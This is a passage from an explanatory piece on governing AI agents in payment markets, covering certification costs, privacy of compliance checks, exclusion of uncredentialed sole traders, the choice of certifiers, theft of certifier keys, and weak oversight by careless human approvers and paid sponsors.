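These designs remove some of the appeal of open markets, because an agent can no longer join and start working right away. If certification costs $20,000 and an agent earns $70 per job, its provider would need 286 jobs to recover the fee, even with no other expenses. A large vendor could spread the cost over thousands of clients, but a student with a good invoice agent might give up. Zhang and Xu expect certification to attract the providers that can comply most cheaply, and warn that needlessly costly or opaque standards would become a barrier to entry.

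Detailed records create a privacy problem, because whoever runs the checks could learn whom the firm pays, how much and when. ChainIT addresses this by disclosing as little as possible. A supplier might learn only that a payment is on hold for manual review, without seeing any identity documents. The law sometimes requires such secrecy, as it does for the suspicious activity reports that US banks file. But secrecy conflicts with the right to appeal, since a firm can't easily contest a decision if nobody is allowed to tell it the reason.

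People without the right credentials could lose access altogether. A sole trader with no passport or suitable phone may be able to run an agent but unable to prove who she is to a remote service. The service could accept weaker evidence in return for a lower limit, such as $50 per payment, or let a local organisation sponsor her. But the low limit may exclude her from better-paid jobs, and a sponsor would have power over her livelihood.

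### Certifiers and careless sponsors

Whoever certifies agents or sponsors can also keep them out. Zhang and Xu compare platforms, government agencies and independent auditors as certifiers. A platform knows its own systems best, but it can use safety rules to exclude competitors. A government agency has less reason to favour a platform's products, but it may be too slow and lack technical knowledge. Where a platform competes with outside agents, Zhang and Xu lean towards independent auditors under public supervision, with published standards and a right of appeal. Having several competing auditors would reduce the power of each, but providers might then choose the most lenient.

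Certifiers are also attractive targets for thieves. A bank that uses ChainIT's system can rely on a small number of ChainIT's keys instead of tracking every agent's key. But if someone stole one of those keys and could use it to issue valid credentials, they might be able to authorise payments for many firms at once.

Finally, a human sponsor or approver may approve requests without checking them. *AuthorityLens* counts a reviewer even if she approves carelessly, so its measure of separation can rise while real oversight gets worse. Suppose the firm receives 200 invoices a month, of which 10 are above $500 and 150 are above $100. Lowering the approval threshold from $500 to $100 would put the owner in the coalition for 140 more payments. But given what is known about consent fatigue, she might check all 150 less carefully than she used to check the 10.

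Sponsors have even less reason to examine agents if they are paid for each one. Someone who vouches for 1,000 agents at $5 a year each would earn $5,000 a year and might never examine any of them. Making her liable for the first $2,000 of any loss would give her a reason to do so. If each agent had a 1% chance per year of causing a loss of at least that size, she could expect to pay $20,000 a year, four times her income. To break even, she would have to accept only agents whose chance of causing such a loss was 0.25% or less. She would also need enough money to cover a loss when it happened, which is easier for a company than for most individuals.
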